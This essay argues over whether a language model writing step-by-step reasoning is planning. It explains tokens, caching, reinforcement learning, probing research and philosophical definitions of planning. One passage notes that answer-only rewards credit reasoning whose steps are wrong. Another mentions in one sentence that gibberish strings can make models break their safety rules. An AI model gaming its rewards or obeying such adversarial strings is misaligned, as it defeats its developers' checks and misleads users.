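# Does Chain-of-Thought Generation Amount to Planning?

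## How a language model writes a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that estimates which word or piece of a word comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When given the question "What is 47 + 38?", a model can reply "85" immediately, or it can first write "Step 1: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Step 2: 4 + 3 + 1 = 8" and then give the answer.

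Numbered steps make a model look as if it is carrying out a plan, and people disagree about whether it is. On the token-only view, the step breaks are just more text, and the model is still predicting one piece of text at a time, which is not planning. On the planning view, writing out intermediate reasoning and then using it is a form of planning, whatever units the reasoning comes in. The two sides have little to dispute about the mechanism, and the sum 47 + 38 is enough to show most of it.

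### Tokens, the context and the forward pass

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model's context is all the tokens it can read when it produces the next one. For the sum, the context is the question plus whatever the model has written so far.

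The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, and its vector at each token position holds 2,880 numbers. These vectors are the hidden states. Each layer does two things: attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final position's hidden state *h* by a matrix *W* that has one column for every token in the vocabulary:

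p(next token | context) = softmax(*hW*)

The product is a list of scores, which softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Software outside the network then picks a token. It may take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. It appends the token to the context, and the next forward pass starts from the longer context. For the sum, leaving out spaces, the loop runs like this:

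| The context ends with | Token appended |
|---|---|
| What is 47 + 38? | Step |
| What is 47 + 38? Step | 1 |
| What is 47 + 38? Step 1 | : |
| … carry 1. Step 2: 4 + 3 + 1 = | 8 |
| … The answer is | 85 |

By the fourth row, the context contains "carry 1", so the pass that produces the 8 can read the carry from there. A model that replies "85" immediately has to handle the carry inside its hidden states. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls unwritten reasoning implicit and written reasoning explicit. Writing steps also adds forward passes, which give the model computing power that a single pass lacks.

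### Step markers are tokens too

A step marker such as "Step 2:" is a few ordinary tokens, and a line break is an ordinary token or part of one. The network produces these tokens with the same formula as any others and runs the same layers before and after them, so no separate routine starts when a marker appears. If the marker changes what follows, it does so because later positions attend to it.

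Some formats go further and reserve tokens for structure alone. One is Harmony, the format on which OpenAI trained gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025). Its seven reserved tokens include one each for opening a message, closing it, marking a channel and ending the whole response. The "analysis" channel holds the chain of thought, "final" holds the answer for the user, and "commentary" is mostly for calls to outside tools.

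The documentation includes a complete output for the question "What is 2 + 2?", both as text and as token numbers. Seven of its 36 tokens are structural (two of the reserved tokens occur twice). In the chain of thought, the model writes that this is simple arithmetic and that it should provide an answer. It then writes "2 + 2 = 4." in the final channel. The digit 2 is token 17 in both the chain of thought and the final channel. The programmer Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning traces "really are just text" and that a parser outside the model routes them into a separate stream.

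Harmony has reserved tokens for separating messages and channels, but not steps. In OpenAI's example of a model announcing an action plan (generate an HTML file, generate a server script, start the server), the ordinary numerals 1, 2 and 3 mark the steps. A developer could reserve a token for "next step", but it would be another vocabulary entry with a vector learned in training, like every other token.

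Ordinary words can affect a model's reasoning as much as reserved tokens. Users set how long gpt-oss reasons by putting "Reasoning: low" or "Reasoning: high" in the instructions at the top of the context. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, switching from low to high raised the larger model's accuracy from 56.3% to 95.8% in OpenAI's own tests. A single reserved token can also turn written reasoning off. Ronacher describes software for DeepSeek's models that does this by inserting the token that closes the reasoning section before the model has written anything.

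Developers can also easily cut text from the context. OpenAI advises them to delete gpt-oss's chain of thought after the model gives a final answer and before the user's next question, unless the model was in the middle of using tools. If the user then asked a follow-up question about 47 + 38, the model's context would include "85" but not the steps that led to it.

### What the network keeps between tokens

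Running every layer over the whole context for each new token would repeat a lot of computation, so practical systems store some of the intermediate results. At each layer, the network computes a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at every position, and a query vector from the hidden state at the current position. It compares the query with every earlier key, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current hidden state. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache.

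Computation at a later position can therefore use more than the written text. When the model writes the 8 in "4 + 3 + 1 = 8", it can use vectors that many layers computed at "carry 1", and those vectors may hold information that the text doesn't state.

Yet the cache holds nothing that can't be computed from the tokens and the network's weights. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its vectors don't change when new tokens arrive. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding with the cache, then again without it, running the whole sequence through the network at every step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

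Thirty tokens from small models is a modest test, but the algebra behind it does not depend on the length of the text or the size of the model. Gemma 3-4B was a complication because 29 of its 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. A shortcut that rebuilt keys and values without tracking positions in that window cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense sentence completion, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. Rerunning the full text on the same model still gave identical output, so the error was in the shortcut.

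The other complication is rounding, which can make cached and uncached generation produce different text even though the two procedures are mathematically the same. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared them in 16-bit arithmetic on school-level word problems, and the two texts differed at some point in all 31,500 pairs of runs. Adding 16-bit numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks. With 32-bit arithmetic, no tokens changed in 600 examples per model.

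So a model halfway through the sum has no record of its work besides its context. People disagree about what this implies for planning.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Researchers had already trained models to write intermediate computations, which they called "scratchpads". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model could do this without extra training. The prompt contained worked examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, and the model continued in the same manner. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Others soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without examples. However, Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks that found large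 gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small gains or even losses elsewhere.

Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason in writing, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Mathematics and code suit this well because a program can check the result. DeepSeek made the approach widely known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) summarises its scoring rule, which gives one reward for a correct final answer and another for output in the required format, but does not evaluate the reasoning itself. The format can be as simple as one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, as in the training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important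 Reasoning* (2026).

For 47 + 38, the rule gives full marks to any attempt that ends in 85, even one that wrongly writes "7 + 8 = 16, carry 1" along the way. This kind of training favours chains of thought that tend to come before right answers. It does not directly require that the steps be correct, or that the answer come from them.

Reinforcement learning seems to make the written steps more useful. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. He had every version answer from the chains of thought written by each version. All the versions did better with chains written after the reinforcement-learning stage. The effect on a model's own answers was weaker. The final version gained 6.2 percentage points from writing out its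 reasoning, but Dalton could not show that this gain was larger than the earliest version's.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Much of the evidence on planning comes from inside the network, and it comes from two sorts of experiment that are easy to confuse.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from hidden states. To find out whether a model represents the carry in 47 + 38, a researcher records hidden states from many sums, labels each one by whether a 1 enters the tens column, and trains the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new sums, the hidden states contain the information. Later layers may still not use it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The probe may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language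 Models* (2025) raises this possibility about probes that recover a correct sum when the model has written a wrong one, since a probe that can read both operands might have learned to add.

In a causal intervention, researchers change the text or a hidden state and measure the effect on the output. For example, they might replace "carry 1" with "carry 0" in the text. If a hidden state encodes the carried 1 and the model uses it, changing that 1 to 0 should change the answer from 85 to 75.

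Dalton used probes to read carries from Olmo's hidden states with accuracy well above chance, but his interventions mostly failed. One method learned which part of a hidden state to swap between two sums with opposite carries. It produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the final version of the model and 1.6% for the earliest. A second method copied whole hidden states from the other sum and never produced the predicted answer. These failures do not prove that the model doesn't use the carries. The information may be spread over more parts of the model than the interventions changed, or the model may not add by carrying in the schoolbook sense.

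The gap also appears outside arithmetic. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six sizes of Pythia model at eight points in their training. The target variable could be read in all 48 combinations of size and training point, but pushing hidden states along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split hidden states into components and removed some of them while a model judged statements true or false. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%.

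*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model failing to use information it has. The prompts assign one word to one key and another word to a second key, with long stretches of filler after each, and then ask for the first word. Models often give the wrong word. When Qwen2.5-3B did so, a probe on its last layer still identified the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model answered none of 400 questions correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the right pairing was restated closer to the question.

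## What counts as planning

In everyday speech, planning means working out what to do before doing it. This definition is too loose to settle whether a chain of thought counts as planning. Researchers in automated planning, reinforcement learning, philosophy of action and language model interpretability all have stricter definitions, and a system can meet one but not another.

One small problem illustrates most of the differences. A robot in a hall has to get into an office. The office door is locked, and the key is on a table in the hall.

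### Searching for a sequence of actions

Automated planning is the branch of AI that builds programs to solve such problems. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso begin by asking what will happen if an agent performs an action, and which actions it should perform to produce a desired effect. They write that most research in the field concerns a restricted form of planning called classical planning.

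A classical planning problem consists of a starting state *s*₀, a goal *g* and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. "Unlock the door" has the precondition that the robot is holding the key and the effect that the door is unlocked. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that takes the world through a series of states:

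*s*ᵢ = result(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *n*

Each action's preconditions must hold in the state just before it, and the goal *g* must hold in the last state, *s*ₙ.

The planner finds the sequence by search. It can try actions from the starting state until some sequence of them gets the robot into the office. It can also work backwards from the goal. To enter the office the robot needs an unlocked door, and to unlock the door it needs the key, which is within reach. Either way, the plan is "pick up the key, unlock the door, go through". Another program then moves the robot.

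A planner of this kind needs little of what people associate with a mind. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) writes that deliberation implies a representation of the problem, a solver, a goal and, potentially, some use of experience.

### Improving a policy with a model of the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, defines planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy, according to Machado, who teaches this definition at the University of Alberta. A model here is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action, and it need not involve language.

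A very simple planning method is random-sample one-step Q-planning, which Kang presents in lecture slides that follow the same book. The program keeps a table of numbers *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. It picks a state and an action at random, gets a predicted reward *r* and next state *s′* from the model, and updates the table:

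*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The number α sets the size of each update, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose entering the office earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. After enough updates, going through the unlocked door is worth 1, unlocking it is worth 0.9 and picking up the key is worth 0.81. Waiting in the hall is worth only 0.729, so the robot picks up the key. The program has planned without writing out a sequence of actions.

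If the robot applied the same formula to things that had really happened to it, that would be learning rather than planning. Once a robot has learned by trial and error to pick up the key, it may do so every time without consulting a model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make this distinction for Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue records of Othello games. Its hidden states represent the board, and when researchers change that representation, the network's next move changes accordingly. They argue that this could still be a sophisticated learned policy, since there is no evidence that the network plays out several possible futures to find the best one.

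### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman asked what plans do for people after they have made them. *Control*, an essay on the functions of intentions, explains that his 1987 work takes intentions about the future as the central case. Starting instead with the intention in an action already under way makes it tempting to reduce intentions to combinations of beliefs and desires. For Bratman, an intention to go on holiday next summer involves commitment as well as beliefs and desires.

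The philosopher Iwan Williams explains the idea in *Iwan Williams*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Someone who intends to go on holiday has settled the matter and will not reopen it without a good reason. They then have to work out how to do it, which includes choosing a destination and buying tickets. An intention also rules out conflicting plans, so someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch should not also plan to leave town for the day. Desires, however, can conflict, since a person can want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight.

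Plans of this sort are usually partial. A plan to go on holiday next summer leaves out the dates and the transport, which the traveller fills in later. A robot that planned in Bratman's way might decide to be in the office by ten before it knew the door was locked. When it found out, it would look for a key, and it would turn down an errand that made it late.

### Planning inside a language model

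Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, offer a definition for planning that a language model carries out in its hidden states, without writing it down. Suppose the context is *n* tokens long. The model is engaging in latent planning if it has a representation of some token or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1.
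- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context in which *t* fits.

Requiring *k* to be greater than 1 excludes the next token, which ordinary prediction already covers. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" first, and "an" is only right because of the word that follows it. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both words, the model meets both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen report finding such representations in Qwen-3 models.

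When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already have a representation of Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it is probably not planning backward from "Austin".

Others use the word more loosely. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used probes to read features of a whole response, such as its length, from the hidden states at the prompt, and call this planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) is somewhere in between. It defines forward planning as earlier hidden states encoding properties of a later token, but for backward planning the model has to use them. Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence, not just a successful probe.

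### Four tests

The four definitions have enough in common to yield four tests. The list is a synthesis and doesn't appear in this form in any of the sources above.

- Outcome: the system represents a future outcome, in text or in hidden states.
- Influence: the system produces its present output because of that outcome, so a different outcome would have led to a different output.
- Alternatives: the system compares more than one way of going on.
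- Follow-through: whatever the system settles on governs its later output.

| Definition | Outcome | Influence | Alternatives | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Required | Required | Required, through search | Not required |
| Reinforcement learning | Required | Required | Usual | Not required |
| Bratman | Required | Required | Usual | Required |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Required | Required | Not required | Required for the planned token |

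Every definition requires an outcome that influences what the system does now, but the definitions differ on the rest because they serve different purposes. Classical planning and reinforcement learning aim to find a good course of action, so comparing options matters a great deal. A search program discards sequences that don't reach the goal, and Q-planning takes the maximum over possible actions. The entry for reinforcement learning is only "usual" because the definition requires a better policy but no particular way of computing it.

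Neither of these traditions puts much weight on following through with a plan. A classical planner succeeds even if nobody carries out its plan, and a reinforcement-learning agent can make a new plan before every action. For Bratman, in contrast, a plan that someone drops at the first distraction is hardly a plan. His account can put less weight on comparing alternatives, since people normally weigh their options before forming an intention, but the intention's role is to settle what they will do.

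No definition requires a plan to be written out in steps. Only classical planning requires discrete steps at all, because its plans are sequences of separate actions, and other kinds of automated planning relax this restriction. The foreword to *Automated Planning and Acting* describes mature methods for continuous change, time and uncertainty. Q-planning proceeds in small increments, and Kang notes that this lets an agent interrupt or redirect it at any time, but these are steps in the computation, not in the plan. A plan in Bratman's sense may have no steps yet, and a latent plan may be a single word.

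### Hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen use the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 to explain why decoding a future token is not enough to distinguish planning from prediction. If a model continues the sequence with 8, 10, 12, a probe could probably read 12 from the hidden states before the model wrote it, so the model may pass the outcome test. It fails the influence test because 8 is the next number whether or not the model has represented 12.

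In a slightly different task, the target would determine the next number. If a user asks the model to get from 6 to 20 in two equal jumps, it has to write 13 first, and with a target of 30 it would have to write 18. But one line of arithmetic gives that number, and there are no options to compare. Most planning involves prediction, but a weather forecast becomes part of a plan only when someone uses it to decide, for example, whether to take an umbrella.

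Two robots might each travel one mile north every day, one because it is bound for the North Pole and the other because it follows a rule to go north. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell them apart by watching. If someone gave the first robot a new destination, it would turn, while the second would keep going north. The influence test therefore depends on what a system would do in different circumstances, which a single stretch of behaviour rarely shows.

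The robot heading for the pole may only be reducing its distance from the target. In that case it resembles a thermostat, which also has a target and acts because of it, so the outcome and influence tests are easy to pass. A crevasse across the route would be a more demanding test. A robot that could compare routes might go south for a while to get around it, while one that only reduced its distance would get stuck.

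A model can produce text that looks like a plan without doing any planning. A pancake recipe, for example, has a goal and numbered actions in a workable order, and a person originally planned it, but a model reciting it may write "whisk the eggs" only because those words usually come at that point in a recipe. One way to test this is to tell the model that there are no eggs. A model that is planning should change the steps that depend on eggs and keep the others.

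A cook who follows a recipe passes the follow-through test because she is carrying out a plan, even though she didn't devise it. In classical planning, the planner is whoever wrote the recipe. On Bratman's view, the cook also has a plan once she has decided to make pancakes tonight, and that decision means she now needs to buy eggs.

Adding 47 and 38 requires serial computation, because the tens column cannot be completed until the carry is known. But a model that follows the schoolbook method does not have to work out that it should start with 7 + 8, because the person who invented column addition already planned the order of the steps. Writing out steps gives a model extra computing power, which it can use for planning but also for any long calculation.

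People often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. A woman who says "The trouble with your brother is" may not have chosen any of the words that come next. If so, she fails the outcome test for the last word of her sentence. But she probably said "trouble" because she knew she was going to complain about the brother, so she passes the test for the gist. Human speakers also use various strategies to plan words ahead, as *What's the plan?* notes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a professor whose broad intention to teach her students contains many narrower ones, such as explaining an objection to utilitarianism. Anyone who claims that a model plans, or doesn't, has to specify at what level of detail.

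### Whether language models have intentions

A classical planner has a goal only in the sense that someone entered one, so it can count as planning whether or not it intends anything. Bratman's definition is more demanding because it treats plans as made of intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) approach the question through two theories of mind. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Representationalists require internal states that represent the world and play the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust internal representations, but they are much less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act.

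Some of the evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. An older version of ChatGPT made higher offers after playing the responder, but its successor's offers did not change. Coding agents are stronger evidence. They break a large task into subgoals, write and test code across many files, and try again when something fails. They also often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it. An interpretationist could naturally describe this as having an intention.

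Goldstein and Levinstein then raise several doubts. An agent gets its goals from a user's prompt and starts afresh each session. Its training may have produced competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The objection they take most seriously is that a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They consider two replies but leave the matter open. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or the varied behaviour might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

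Some of these doubts count against planning more than others. A classical planner also gets its goal from outside, and a plan for one task only has to last as long as the task. Instability is a bigger problem, because a plan that disappears when someone rephrases the request would fail the follow-through test.

Williams, in the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, breaks the question into parts. He surveys five properties that philosophers associate with intentions and checks two kinds of internal state against them. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview he goes through the five:

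- Directive function: an intention aims to change the world, while a belief aims to match it.
- Distality: it can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- Abstraction: it can be as vague as "get a well-paying job" or as exact as a dance move.
- Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it constrains other intentions and calls for means to its end.

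One of his two candidates is the function vector, an internal state that makes a model perform a type of task. If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old", followed by "up", the model answers "down". When researchers extracted the state responsible and inserted it while the model was processing the word "common" alone, the model answered "rare". Williams and Tim Bayne had already suggested in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that such states may do part of what intentions do in guiding action. The other candidate is the output feature, a state that promotes a particular output, sometimes well before the model writes it.

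Williams finds a fairly strong case for distality and abstraction in both candidates, and for planning in output features. The case for directive function is more complicated. While a model is reading a prompt, the candidate states are not producing any output, so they may describe the text rather than direct output. Also, on some theories, a state has the function of directing output only if training selected it for doing so, and a model that learned only to predict existing text did not generate any during training.

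The case that models plan is weakest on commitment. When a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for several possible rhymes are active at once, and all of them affect what it writes. Williams suggests that if the model wrote the line ten times, it might end on the most likely word seven times and on other words three times. The features make some endings more likely but don't commit the model to one. This makes the process harder to call planning under Bratman's definition. It is less of a problem under the alternatives test, because several options are present, though nothing shows that the model compares their consequences.

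*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues against identifying beliefs and intentions from internal states alone. Ward and colleagues (2024) formally define an agent's intention in terms of its reasons for making a decision, and use this definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour.

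Williams's two candidates are both hidden states, whereas written text records only the option that was sampled, and this difference matters for commitment. Before a model generates "First I will factor the equation", several openings may be likely. Afterwards, the context contains that opening and none of the others, and every later forward pass can use it. The sentence is a commitment in Bratman's sense only if its presence in the context is why the model then factors the equation.

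## The argument that steps are only tokens

The token-only view begins with facts about the mechanism that both sides accept. In full, the argument runs:

1. In each forward pass, the model only computes a probability distribution over the next token from the context.
2. A step marker is one or more tokens, and the network processes it like any other token.
3. So the model has no unit that corresponds to a step.
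4. Planning requires putting steps in order, with each step as a unit.
5. So a model that writes its answer in steps is not planning.

The first two premises describe the network accurately, as long as "only" refers to its output. The third line does not follow from them, and the fourth is true of only some kinds of planning. A version of the argument with a weaker conclusion avoids both problems.

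### The strongest version

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) put forward this version in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They accept that models solve more problems when they write intermediate tokens first, but they object to calling those tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". Their test for using those words is whether the prompt and the intermediate tokens lead to the solution in some logical way. Changing the probabilities of later tokens is not enough, because any text in the context does that.

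Proponents of this argument think that the appearance of the text is weak evidence about whether a model is planning. Models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people working through problems, so they write "hmm" and "wait a minute" where people would. These words may not serve the same function for the model as for a person, and training that scores only the final answer does nothing to make them do so. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, wrote in a mixture of English and Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on carefully edited English.

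Their best-known example is the "aha moment". DeepSeek's researchers listed among their most impressive observations that R1 would write "aha" partway through a solution, as if it had suddenly realised something. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no such internal state, and that the next forward pass differs from the one before "aha" only in having one more token in its context.

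They also suggest another explanation for why intermediate tokens help, which they call prompt augmentation. Let *T* be a task and *A* some extra text. For many tasks there may be an *A* such that

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

On this account, training teaches the model to write a suitable *A* for each task, such as "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1" for 47 + 38. But the inequality can hold even if *A* makes no sense to a reader. People have found strings of apparent gibberish that cause a model to break its own safety rules when added to a prompt, so text without readable meaning can have large effects.

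This is a good reason to doubt that a chain of thought must be a plan, but it does not rule out that it is one. "First pick up the key, then unlock the door" also satisfies the inequality if it makes a model more likely to get the robot into the office, because a plan is one kind of prompt augmentation. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only if text that is useless as a plan helps just as much, which is why the group has trained models on traces taken from the wrong problems.

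Kambhampati and colleagues argue that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, though they accept that the tokens sometimes do. Their criticism concerns what a user can learn by reading the text, and they exempt research on how the tokens help the model. They also exclude tool calls, such as commands to run a program or delete a file, because these have effects outside the text that the model may be unable to undo.

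### What changes at "aha"

When a model writes "aha", it adds only one token to the context, but one token can make a large difference, as the carried 1 does in 47 + 38.

The claim that nothing changes inside the model is harder to defend. Suppose "aha" has a probability of 0.001 at most points in a solution and 0.6 at one point. The model computes these probabilities from the hidden state at the final position, using the same matrix every time. The hidden state must therefore be different at the point where "aha" becomes likely, before the word appears.

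The change might mean that the network has detected an error in the working above, or that human solutions of this kind often contain an "aha" at about this length. A researcher could test this by planting errors in some solutions and not in others, then checking whether "aha" becomes more probable after the errors. The word alone can't show which explanation is right, particularly since sampling will occasionally pick a token with a probability of 0.001. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word is poor evidence of a realisation, but their reason, that only the context has changed, is wrong.

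### Whether a planner could write one token at a time

The first premise is often put as "it's just next-token prediction". Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, attributes the clearest statement of this view to the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. But Shanahan finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before. Grzankowski objects that the description leaves too much out, because how a system was trained and what it outputs do not explain how it arrives at the output.

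*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a model lacks an ability because its operations are next-token predictions. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is just neurons firing. The argument would work only with further evidence that a next-token predictor can't plan.

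Probability theory makes such evidence hard to find. By the chain rule, the probability of any sequence of tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁) × p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Take the robot that needs to get into the locked office, and suppose that the office also has a window that it can reach with a ladder. A perfect planner considers all the two-word plans and rejects the ones that fail. It prefers the door but sometimes chooses the window for variety:

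| Plan | Probability of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| key, door | 0.75 |
| ladder, window | 0.25 |
| key, window | 0 |
| ladder, door | 0 |

A program can write these plans one word at a time by sampling the first word and then the second. The probability of each first word is the sum of the rows that begin with it, which is 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 for "key" and 0.25 for "ladder". After "key", the probability of "door" is 0.75 ÷ 0.75 = 1. After "ladder", the probability of "window" is also 1. The program will therefore write "key, door" three-quarters of the time and "ladder, window" one-quarter of the time, exactly as the planner does, and will never write "key, window".

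Now suppose someone bars the window. The robot can still pick up the ladder, but the planner no longer chooses any plan that begins with it, so the probability of "ladder" as the first word falls from 0.25 to 0. The barred window changes the distribution for the first word, even though it would have mattered only at the second. An observer who saw only the words could not tell whether they came from the planner or from a next-word predictor with the same probabilities.

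Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what such a predictor has to compute. They start with a model that gives a score to each complete sequence, and they show how to turn it into one that scores the next token and produces the same sequences with the same probabilities. Each token's score has two parts:

score(token) = *r*(token) + *V*(context + token)

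Here *r* is the token's immediate reward, and *V* is the value of everything that could come after it. *V* is calculated by taking the exponential of the score of every possible next token, adding these up and taking the logarithm. Those scores contain their own *V* terms, so the calculation extends to the end of the sequence.

In the example with the window unbarred, suppose "key, door" has a total score of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), "ladder, window" has a score of 0, and the two failing plans have scores so low that they barely affect the probabilities. If all the reward comes with the second word, *r* is 0 for both "key" and "ladder", so their scores of 1.10 and 0 come entirely from what can follow them. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same as before.

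So looking ahead is compatible with predicting the next token, and a perfect predictor of a planner's text would have to look ahead. An actual language model may be far from perfect. Computing *V* exactly means covering every possible continuation, and a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's allows about 10⁵³ sequences of ten tokens. The network has to approximate *V* in one forward pass, from only the preceding tokens. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and their numerical tests used tiny models with small vocabularies so that they could compute everything exactly.

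### What the chain rule leaves open

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) accepts the chain-rule reply but points out that it concerns only what a next-token predictor can represent. Training may not produce a predictor that plans. In standard training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an example given the correct earlier tokens.

"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" shows how training a model to predict the next token can fail, using a map on which several paths lead out from a central point. The model has to write out the path to a given goal. The only hard choice is which path to take first, because each point after that leads to just one other. In training, the model sees the correct first point whenever it has to predict the second, so it can get most tokens right by looking up the next connection. It learns this shortcut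 and never learns to make the first choice. Both types of network in the experiment failed, even on new maps of the same kind they had trained on.

Blondel and colleagues respond that teacher forcing would produce a predictor that looks ahead if capacity were unlimited and optimisation perfect, so the difficulty must be in reaching that predictor, not in the training objective. Who is right makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether a particular model plans. Both sides treat planning as something that training may or may not produce, and neither thinks that the output format decides it.

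Another worry is that a model cannot take back a token it has written. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this as a problem with carrying out a plan rather than having one. A model could know the right next move at nearly every point and still make a mistake somewhere. Software that checked the model's output and backtracked after an error could then recover the plan.

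Researchers can also build explicit look-ahead into a model that writes one token at a time. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause at selected positions and feed their hidden states back into the network for several rounds before choosing the next token. They trained the models to predict upcoming tokens during these extra rounds. These models did substantially better than ordinary ones on mazes, Sudoku and a logic test, which suggests that ordinary training produces less planning than it could. Two models can therefore write in exactly the same format even if only one has a built-in procedure for looking ahead.

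### Whether steps have to be built in

The third line of the argument is that the network has no unit for a step because it has no built-in one. This inference already fails for words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The vocabulary has no entry for the whole word, and the splits don't fall between its meaningful parts. GPT-4 can still define metaphysics and use the word correctly, so it must have learned to treat the three tokens together.

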